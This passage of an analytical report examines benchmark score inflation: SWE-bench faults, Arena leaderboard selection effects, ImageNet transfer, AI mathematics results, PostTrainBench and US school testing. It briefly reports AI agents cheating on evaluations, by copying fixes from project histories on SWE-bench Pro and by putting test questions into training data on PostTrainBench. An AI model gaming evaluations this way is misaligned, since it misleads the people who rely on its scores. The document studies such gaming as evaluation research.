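Faulty grading cannot explain the whole 57-point rise. Even if the best model passed every broken task and the earlier model passed none, 22.9 points would have come from sound tasks. Lenient tests account for 9.4 points at most. The other faults mainly cause correct fixes to fail, so they usually lower scores.

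Yet the best model must have passed some tasks whose tests were too strict or whose instructions were incomplete. If lenient tests explain 30 of the 56 broken tasks in the first column, or 69 of the 105 in the second, that leaves 26 to 36, an approximate count because a task can have several faults. A model could pass such a task by inferring the missing detail from nearby code, which is a real skill, or by recalling the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models cheated more directly by copying solutions from the projects' histories, and the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro for that reason.

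The gain on sound tasks is harder to divide between skill and preparation. Two models lost 13 and 16 points on MaxxBench's altered software tasks, and a similar loss on Pro would equal about a quarter of Pro's 57-point rise. This rough estimate leaves out any benefit from practising that type of task. Many commercial training environments copy SWE-bench's format, so developers had plenty of opportunity for such practice. Better connecting software may also have contributed, as it did in Epoch's tests on Verified.

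### Would a project accept the fixes?

The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to merge into its official code, may reject a fix that passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a study in which four maintainers from three projects in Verified reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. Nearly all the AI fixes had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which fixes were written by humans.

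The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, so their standards were strict or inconsistent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which would raise a rate of 34 percent to 50 percent. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 points below test scores, compared with 35 points before it, and the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

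Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem, even though they passed the tests. Only this second group shows that the tests failed to check whether the software worked. SWE-bench was never meant to grade style, which is like maintainability in the bug-fixing example from multitask theory.

In that example, a stronger reward for bug fixing reduced the effort spent on maintainability. METR's results don't show such a decline. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, although GPT-5 was clearly weaker there than Anthropic's models. Acceptance rates rose about 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had led the field at their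 release. These results are good evidence of a gap between acceptance rates and test scores, but only weak evidence that it was growing.

METR's comparison is also unfavourable to the models in one way, because they had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be larger or smaller today.

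### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ranks

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so there are no fixed questions or answer key. It began in 2023 as an academic project. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that every major lab uses it and that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026. Arena therefore has a commercial reason to please the developers who buy its evaluations, but also a reason to keep those evaluations credible.

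Arena calculates scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for rating players from the results of their matches. If models A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the probability that a voter prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}.$$

The top models have very close scores. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the first-ranked model won only 58 percent of its votes against the twentieth. By the formula, that is a lead of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place, so a little luck can move a model several places.

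### Testing many versions and releasing one

Suppose a company has three versions of a model, all with a true score of 1200. Because the number of votes is limited, each version's measured score is equally likely to be 1190, 1200 or 1210. If the company tests one version, its expected score is 1200. If it tests all three and releases the top scorer, there are 27 equally likely combinations of results. The best score is 1210 in 19 of them, 1200 in seven and 1190 in one, for an average of 1206.7. The company gains nearly seven points on average, or about two places, without improving the model. Testing N versions and releasing the top scorer is called best-of-N submission.

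Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, showed that companies could do this on a large scale. They found 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in the month before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and academic labs had none. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclosed this.

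Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Private testing also gives a company access to users' requests, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test based on Arena requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but there was little benefit on other tasks, as one would expect from test-specific preparation.

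### Arena's reply

Arena's *Our Response* disputes the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. Arena said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit several versions, and that it had tested more unreleased models for Cohere than for OpenAI or xAI. It also pointed out, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. This does not answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two such scores will choose the higher one.

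Arena had a stronger case against the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues put the gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points in one passage, but the gain from testing 20 at about 50 points in another. Both figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had to assume. Arena estimated the gain at 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrived.

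As a rough check, the margins of error in the experiment with identical copies imply that chance moves a score by about 11 points (one standard deviation). With 27 equally good versions, the highest score would be about 22 points too high on average. If as many people vote after the release as before it, and Arena combines all the votes, the excess falls to about 11 points. Early rankings could therefore be wrong by several places, but the error would fade as votes accumulated.

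If a developer chooses a version that voters really prefer, new votes do not remove its advantage. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but whether it is one depends on how well voters' taste matches what other users need. In April 2025, Meta's leading entry turned out to be a special version of Llama 4, so its score was for a different model from the one the public could download. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model for human preference, and added the public version (Willison, 2025).

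### How Arena changed its rules

LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, had already limited the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. After the dispute, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, promised to mark a score as provisional if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and to keep the mark until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that had effectively disappeared from voting, compared with 47 that were officially retired, and the site promised a public list of retired models. It also agreed to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard.

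Arena later tightened its rules further, closing the gap that Meta's entry had exposed. Its April 30 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), treats any score based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If Arena lists a model before its official release, the developer must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs.

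Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private versions and sets no fixed limit on the number. Arena sends the results of these tests only to the developer. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently.

### Adding near-copies and choosing competitors

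Developers can gain from luck even without private testing. Hays and colleagues studied developers openly submitting several near-copies of one model. Each copy gets its own set of votes, which gives the developer another chance to rank first by luck. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10 percent chance of first place. If one of them enters five copies instead, there are 14 entries, and its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36 percent.

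In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, adding one extra copy raised some models by seven or more places in the ranking. Copies helped more in categories with fewer votes, such as coding. The simulations assumed that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so the problem would exist even if everyone voted honestly.

A developer can also benefit if someone adds copies of a different model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategic nomination. It works because Bradley-Terry rankings behave much like the Borda count, a voting system in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks another candidate below it.

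Suppose that voters rank models, and each model earns a point every time a voter ranks it above another model. Three voters prefer model B to model A and two prefer A to B, so B wins by three points to two. When somebody adds model C, the first three voters rank the models B, A, C, and the other two rank them A, C, B. A now has seven points, B has six and C has two. A has moved ahead of B, although no voter has changed their mind about those two models. On benchmarks that use mean win rate, adding a model can also change the order of the others.

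Fleisig and colleagues tested this on about 100,000 real Arena votes covering 55 models. For each model, they added ten copies of whichever competitor helped it most. The largest gain was 15 places, from nineteenth to fourth, and most gains were between one and seven places. This shows how sensitive the ranking is to added copies, but a company would find it hard to add them on Arena today, because Arena decides which models to list and accepts them only from their original developers.

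### Which remedies address which problem

Private tasks are the most direct defence against recall. Specific Labs licensed code from real companies for a test whose solutions are not on the public internet. Its *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the best system, which used Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8 percent of attempts. The private tasks may be harder, and there are only ten of them, so this result does not show that the 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro was inflated.

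Keeping a benchmark private also makes its mistakes harder for outsiders to find. OpenAI could audit the 731 tasks in Pro because Scale AI had published them. By contrast, Ganhotra notes that OpenAI advertised a score of 73.1 percent for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding test without describing its tasks or how anyone had checked them.

Regularly replacing a benchmark's tasks lets outsiders inspect the old ones while models are tested on new ones. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each programming problem appeared, so evaluators can test a model only on problems published after its training. But new tasks can have the same faults as the old ones. Programmers wrote each SWE-bench test to check one particular change, and collecting more tests of that kind would produce more that reject other correct solutions. OpenAI now recommends that experienced programmers write tasks specifically for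 testing models, which costs more.

Submission limits reduce the gains from luck but do not address recall. If chance typically moves scores by 11 points, choosing the best of three equal versions adds about 9 points on average, while choosing the best of 27 adds about 22. A limit would do little for SWE-bench because developers can run the public tasks on their own computers as often as they like. It would also deprive honest developers of feedback.

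Hays and colleagues propose an alternative for Arena that does not need a limit. Developers would rank their own models before seeing the results, and no model could score higher than one its developer had ranked above it. For example, if a developer submitted two copies of a model that scored 1195 and 1210, and had ranked the first copy higher, the second copy's score would be cut to 1195. The developer cannot know in advance which copy will score higher by chance, so on average it gains almost nothing from the extra one. The method could distort the ranking if developers misjudge their models, so one version of the method ignores the developers' order once there are enough votes to determine the correct one.

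Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail. It would describe how people checked the tasks, any unstated test requirements, and any evidence of leaks. It would also give a second score on the cleanest tasks. AI companies already publish parts of this. OpenAI noted evidence of memorization on SWE-bench Pro in its launch announcement for GPT-5.5, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records changes to its scoring methods.

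An audit trail lets customers discount the results, though it does not stop developers from preparing for the test. OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task in Pro. If it had, anyone with a model's task-by-task results could calculate the model's score on the sound tasks alone, instead of relying on the wide limits in the table above. But a published list of hidden requirements would also help developers train for the test. An evaluator could avoid this by showing private tasks to an independent auditor and publishing only the auditor's findings and the score on the tasks that passed the audit.

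## When does aiming at a benchmark produce the skill itself?

Aiming at a benchmark tends to build the target skill if the test samples the skill widely, shortcuts take more effort than learning the skill, and training transfers to tasks outside the test. ImageNet, a test of image recognition, met these conditions well in its early years and less well later. In mathematics, AI models first scored high on benchmarks and then produced proofs that nobody had found before. This is strong evidence of skill, although developers also aimed at famous problems directly. On PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI can train other AI, a score can rise through a shortcut.

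### What the three conditions require

A test samples a skill widely if a high score requires most of what the skill involves. Adding questions does not widen the sample if they all come from one narrow source. Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish whether a score predicts results on other benchmarks from whether it reflects the skill in general. Researchers can answer the first question mostly with evidence, by running the other benchmarks, but the second also requires an argument about what the skill includes.

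The way test makers choose questions can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose they try 1,000 questions on one model and keep only the 300 that it gets wrong. That model scores zero when the benchmark launches. If its mistakes were pure luck, a new model of equal ability would score 70 percent. The blogger shash42 gives a version of this example in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* and concedes that mistakes are not pure luck. But even a little luck would make scores rise faster than the skill.

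Developers look for the cheapest way to raise a score. Suppose a shortcut costs $1 million per point but can add at most 10 points, while real learning costs $2 million per point. A developer who wants 30 points will get 10 from the shortcut and the other 20 from real learning. A gain can therefore be partly real even when a cheaper shortcut exists. However, some shortcuts can account for much of a score. On MMMU Pro, a test of understanding images, shash42 reports that at least half of the questions can be answered correctly without the image.

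Transfer is the hardest condition to check, because a model could learn each kind of question on a broad test separately and gain nothing on the kinds left out. The evidence has to come from tasks that developers did not train for. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, and that they do nearly as well on MirrorCode in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Epoch still considers it an open question how far such transfer extends, especially to work that is hard to check.

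### ImageNet on new photographs

In the ImageNet challenge, a system had to name the object in a photograph from a list of 1,000 classes. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.57 percent in 2015. The turning point came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. The photographs were varied for their time, because the organisers looked for differences in size, pose and lighting, but the classes were uneven, with 90 of them dog breeds.

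By 2019, researchers had tuned their systems on the same test images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked whether this had inflated the scores in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and had online workers select them by nearly the same procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. The table shows how often each model's first guess was right.

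| Model | Original images (%) | New images (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error between the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

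Here $L$ is the error rate, and $D$ and $D'$ are the populations of images behind the old and new sets. The first part is the effect of tuning on the old images. The second arises if the two populations differ in difficulty. The third is chance, which can account for only about one percentage point with 10,000 images.

If tuning were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. They lost the least. Across all the models, the best-fitting line was

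$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2,$$

so each point gained on the old images came with slightly more than a point on the new ones. From AlexNet to PNASNet, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old images and 28.2 on the new ones.

Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to harder images and tested this by changing how they selected images. When they used the photographs that workers had most often matched to the class, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test, rather than 12 points lower. Small choices by the test makers thus had a large effect on absolute scores, but not on the models' ranking or gains. The experiment cannot rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount, but this would not make progress look faster.

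ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test from 2026, shows a similar pattern. It measures whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100 percent for Astra and 78.5 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the models might have read about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0 percent on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5 percent. The perfect score greatly overstated how often Astra could exploit a new flaw, yet its lead over the older model grew from 21.5 to 33.5 points. Part of that growth is an artefact, because Astra could not score above 100 percent on the first test.

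### Beyond photographs from the web

Classifying new ImageNet photographs is still the same task. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) tested transfer to other tasks by training 16 networks further on each of 12 other image collections and then evaluating them. Networks with higher ImageNet scores usually did better on these collections. Freiesleben and Zezulka also describe ImageNot, a later collection built as an alternative to ImageNet. Six well-known methods that had improved ImageNet scores brought similar gains when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot.

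Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, noticed that all 12 of those collections came from the web, like ImageNet. They chose six sets of images that experts had gathered for a practical purpose, and tuned 19 models on each. For models that scored above 70 percent on ImageNet, the table shows how many points they gained on each task for every extra ImageNet point.

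| Task | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in human cells | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.01 |
| Classifying satellite images | 0.00 |

A flat line could mean that a task was already nearly solved. Fang and colleagues could check this for the tasks that came from Kaggle contests by comparing their models with the winning entries. For eye disease, the winning entry scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With extra data and larger images, ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and ResNet-152, a larger model that does better on ImageNet, reached 0.890. The better ImageNet model did not help even though there was still room to improve. Varying the colours and angles of the training images did help. The satellite images did not come from a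 contest, so the same check was not possible, and that line may be flat because the task was nearly solved.

Models that scored below 70 percent on ImageNet, such as AlexNet, did clearly worse on the practical tasks than later models. Competition for ImageNet scores therefore improved image recognition broadly at first, but later mostly improved recognition of pictures like ImageNet's. The conditions can hold when a benchmark is new and weaken as developers run out of improvements that help everywhere.

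### From FrontierMath to unsolved problems

FrontierMath scores rose much faster than forecasters expected. Benjamin Todd had predicted 32 percent by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94 percent by September, according to his *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). On Tier 4, the hardest part, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13 percent) in a run described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI later reported 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

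OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see some of the problems, but this cannot explain most of the rise in scores, because Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, scored 87.8 percent on Tier 4. Training on similar problems is a more plausible contributor. A high FrontierMath score is good evidence that a model can solve very hard problems with known answers, but weaker evidence that it can solve problems whose answers nobody knows.

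Models then began to solve those too. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven Millennium problems. On November 20 Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

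No model could have memorised these proofs, because they did not yet exist, and no benchmark supplied an answer to aim at. Since developers train heavily on mathematics with checkable answers, the most likely explanation is that this training built an ability that extends to open questions. This is real transfer, but over a moderate distance, because both the training and the research involve solving problems and proving results.

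### Aiming at famous problems

A problem's fame acts as a benchmark incentive, and companies pursued the best-known problems directly. The Korean news report *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고* (Hong, 2026) describes how OpenAI put thousands of AI agents to work on Navier–Stokes. In 88 hours they exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of imitating an approach his team had spent months developing. OpenAI denied having had access to the work. In the Riemann case, Alpöge guided the approach, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

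A proof found through concentrated effort is no less correct, but the effort limits what it implies about other problems, because most of them will not get thousands of agents or an expert guide. Epoch AI calls such a result an "existence proof", meaning that it shows what AI can do at its best. To estimate how often AI succeeds, one needs a list of problems chosen in advance and the results for all of them, including the failures.

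Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 important unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Five models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 percent, and the other four solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total, Astra solved five.

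The Erdős problems are much harder than those in Tier 4, and the models also had to write their proofs in Lean, so the fall from 97.6 percent on Tier 4 to 3 percent here doesn't measure score inflation. It does show that a nearly perfect score reveals little about the limits of a skill. Those limits are also moving. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and reported solutions or progress on 372, about 9 percent. Few of the 4,000 can have been famous, so this result is better evidence of general ability than any single celebrated proof.

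The most useful check on untargeted mathematics is First Proof, a project that tests systems on ten research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system in the October 2026 round answered nine correctly. GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven, at a cost of $36. Thirty experts graded the answers, and wrong ones lost points, which discouraged guessing.

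The experts also judged qualities that an automatic proof checker does not assess. Only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and the writing was generally weak. Multitask theory predicts this pattern when training rewards correct answers but does not measure explanation, though explanation may simply be harder to learn.

A system built on Kimi K3, a model with openly available weights, solved none of the ten problems. In May, Epoch estimated that open models were only about four months behind closed ones on general benchmarks, but the First Proof graders placed this system below the best model from ten months earlier. Ten problems is a small sample, but the result suggests that models from different developers can differ more in research ability than their similar benchmark scores imply.

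### The Fields medallists' objection

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a statement on September 11, 2026, against using famous problems as a benchmark. It appeared between the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes its central claim, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for "conceptual understanding and insight". The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems. They argue that famous problems were useful milestones because whoever solved one had usually found a new method that other mathematicians could learn and use.

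The objection is about which skill is the target. The companies have clearly improved the skill of finding correct proofs, but a proof is evidence of understanding only as long as finding one requires new ideas that people can absorb. The medallists also think the race is "detrimental to the science of mathematics", and Campbell warned about this kind of damage to the activity itself as well as to the measure.

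Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that the idea of understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. In Nguyen's view, groups of mathematicians could interpret AI proofs in the same way.

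The length of a computer-checked proof does not show whether people can understand it. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, on distances between points, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked an earlier result that the paper could cite. The Riemann proof may likewise be understandable, even though it first appeared as 17 million lines of Lean. Nguyen is right that people can learn from such proofs. First Proof's grades for exposition support the medallists on a narrower point, that a system can become very good at proving theorems without becoming equally good at explaining them.

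### New games and paid projects

ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test learning itself. The model plays unfamiliar games without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but every leading model scored below 1 percent. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup, according to Buntz's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). The model scored 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own connecting software, which preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

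The 37-point difference in September came from changes to the software around the same model. OpenAI says the changes better match real-world use and do not specifically target the test. If so, the higher score is a better guide for customers who use that software, while the lower one is better for comparing companies on equal terms. The rise under either setup shows that models can now learn the rules of small, self-contained games by playing them.

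It does not show that they can learn any unfamiliar activity, because developers could have built similar games for practice once the format was public. In August 2026 Epoch AI described another test, EBR-bench, in which models play a long board game repeatedly. The models played reasonably well but barely improved with experience. These results show that success at one kind of learning need not carry over to another, though they predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer models may do better.

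The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on real projects from freelancing websites, and people judge whether the work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* and found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Astra had scored almost perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's software, so its mastery of new games was a poor guide to how well it would complete paid projects.

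Shortcuts are hard to take on the Remote Labor Index, because the model has to produce something that a person will accept in place of professional work. The rise in scores on it is therefore the most direct evidence here that AI has become more useful to customers. But the index covers only work that a client can describe in advance and hand over, so it provides little evidence about jobs in which the goals change or much depends on colleagues. Developers have also been buying office tasks for training, so freelance work is now a target too.

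### PostTrainBench and copied reasoning

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures whether AI agents can carry out post-training, a central part of AI research. An agent gets a small base model, one benchmark on which to improve the model's score, internet access and ten hours on a single powerful processor. The test covers four base models and seven benchmarks. In March 2026 the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score to 23.2 percent, from 7.5 percent for the base models. The versions that their makers had post-trained scored 51.1 percent.

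Much of the agents' gain was in following the format, since the untrained models scored 18.1 percent when they were first shown a few example answers. Agents did best on narrow targets. One trained Gemma-3-4B to 89 percent on a test of using software tools, against 67 percent for Google's official version. The agent's model was less versatile, because the agent trained it for that one test while Google built its version for general use.

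Some agents cheated. One put ten copies of all 448 questions from a science test into its training data. Rank and colleagues had a language model look for such behaviour and gave any agent it caught the untrained model's score, so those agents gained nothing by cheating.

The rules still allowed an easier method called distillation, in which an agent downloads worked solutions written by a stronger model and trains the small model to imitate them. shash42 argues that this is the most promising strategy, because ten hours on one processor is too little for much reinforcement learning. The two best models at the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, used it in most runs. When an agent uses distillation, a large part of its score depends on finding the best recent model to copy.

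Distillation is a legitimate technique, and Rank and colleagues expected agents to need it, or something more inventive, to match the official models. But people read PostTrainBench as a sign of whether AI can improve the most advanced AI, and the developer of the most advanced model has no stronger model to copy. By November 2026, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported 36.5 percent for an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the four base models, against 44.8 percent for the official version. It is unclear from that score alone how much came from better research and how much from having better models to imitate.

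Researchers have also started to train agents for this kind of task. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces many post-training tasks for agents to practise on. If evaluators banned agents from using the outputs of stronger models, this practice would be more likely to teach them how to improve a model without that help. Testing each trained model on benchmarks the agent had not been told about would also show whether the model had gained a broader skill.

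## What have high-stakes school tests shown?

Rewards for school test scores have produced both score inflation and real learning, sometimes on the same test. In one American district, pupils' mathematics scores were about half a school year higher on the test that counted than on the one it replaced. In Texas and Chicago, scores rose much faster on rewarded tests than on unrewarded ones. Yet a national law that tied consequences to scores raised fourth graders' mathematics results on a separate test used as a check, and pressure on some Texas high schools raised their pupils' earnings years later.

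### How test scores came to decide so much

During the late 1980s and the 1990s, many American states began rewarding or punishing teachers and principals according to their pupils' test scores (VoxEU). *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) reports that 25 states had laws linking pupils' promotion or graduation to test results, 18 rewarded school staff for good results, and 20 penalised them for bad ones. According to *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003), nearly every state had either tied school funding to scores or made pupils pass an exam to graduate. In California, teachers at schools with large gains could earn bonuses of up to $25,000 (*Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, NBER, 2003).

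The No Child Left Behind Act, which Congress passed in 2001, extended the approach to the whole country. States had to test pupils in grades three to eight every year and judge schools by the results. If a school fell short for several years, its district had to let pupils transfer and offer them extra help such as tutoring. The worst schools could be closed or lose their staff.

In 1988 John Cannell reported that almost every state claimed to be above the national average. This is possible because test publishers set the "average" by testing a sample of pupils and may keep using it for years. If scores rise in the meantime, most states can beat the old average. But no one could tell from the scores alone whether the rise came from learning or from test preparation.

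### What an audit test can show

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is the usual audit test for American schools. Congress requires it, and a federal statistics agency runs it with representative samples of pupils. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) explain that NAEP suits this purpose partly because trained administrators give the test rather than class teachers. No pupil or school receives a score, so teachers gain nothing by preparing for it. Each pupil also answers only some of the questions, which lets NAEP cover far more of a subject than one child could in a sitting.

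Suppose that scores rise by $g_R$ on a rewarded test and by $g_A$ on the audit test, with both gains measured in standard deviations (a unit based on how widely pupils' scores vary). The estimate of score inflation is then

$$\text{inflation} = g_R - g_A.$$

This estimate is exact only if the rewarded test and the audit test cover the same skill and preparing for the first does not help on the second. It is too low if preparation also helps a little on the audit test, and too high if the rewarded test covers useful material that the audit test omits, because it then counts some real learning as inflation.

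Pupils may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count. Klein and colleagues argue that this should not distort NAEP's trends much, since pupils have equally little reason to try every year.

### The district that changed its test

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) studied third graders in a large, poor urban district that published each school's typical score. In 1987 the district switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another. In 1990, after schools had used the new test for four years, the researchers gave the old one to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

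The district reported scores as grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is average for a child in the seventh month of third grade, and each 0.1 is one month of a ten-month school year. The table shows the median school's score.

| | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

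Published mathematics scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed, but had recovered on the new test by 1990. On the old test, however, the pupils of 1990 scored four months below those of 1986. After the researchers adjusted for the age of the two tests' national averages, the median school scored about six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

The 1986 pupils had attended schools that prepared for the old test and the 1990 pupils had not, so scores could have fallen by four months without children learning less. If skill stayed the same, four months is an estimate of how inflated the 1986 scores were. The study cannot show whether skill did stay the same, because nobody gave an audit test in 1986.

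Reading scores followed a less regular pattern. They fell by eight months in 1987 and had regained only one month by 1990. The 1990 pupils again scored four months below their predecessors on the old test, but the median school did about equally well on both tests that year. This pattern would appear if schools had inflated their reading scores on the old test but never on the new one, although differences between the tests could also explain it. In vocabulary, the 1990 pupils scored nearly four months lower on the old test than pupils had in 1986.

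Koretz and colleagues checked whether pupils had not bothered with a test that didn't count. A few weeks after the official test, they gave some pupils a parallel form of it, with different questions of the same kind. Scores were within a month of each other, so lack of effort was probably not the cause, although practice from the first sitting could have hidden a small effect. Other pupils took a test the researchers had written to cover the same content, partly with open-ended questions. These pupils scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading than on the official test, even after an adjustment for the harder types of question. The preparation had helped pupils answer new questions in the familiar format, but it helped much less when the same content was tested in other ways.

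Changes in the pupil population do not explain the results either, since the share of minority pupils in the typical school moved by less than two percentage points. The gap between the tests varied widely among the 36 schools. Five scored at least a year lower in mathematics on the old test than on the new one, and one scored more than three years lower.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of research on score inflation, objects that the study concerned an unidentified district and unidentified tests. The objection is fair, because nobody else can check the data or repeat the study there. The researchers had promised confidentiality to get access, and another district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared being identified. Their findings are much more persuasive because later studies found similar gaps in places that were identified.

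### The "Texas miracle"

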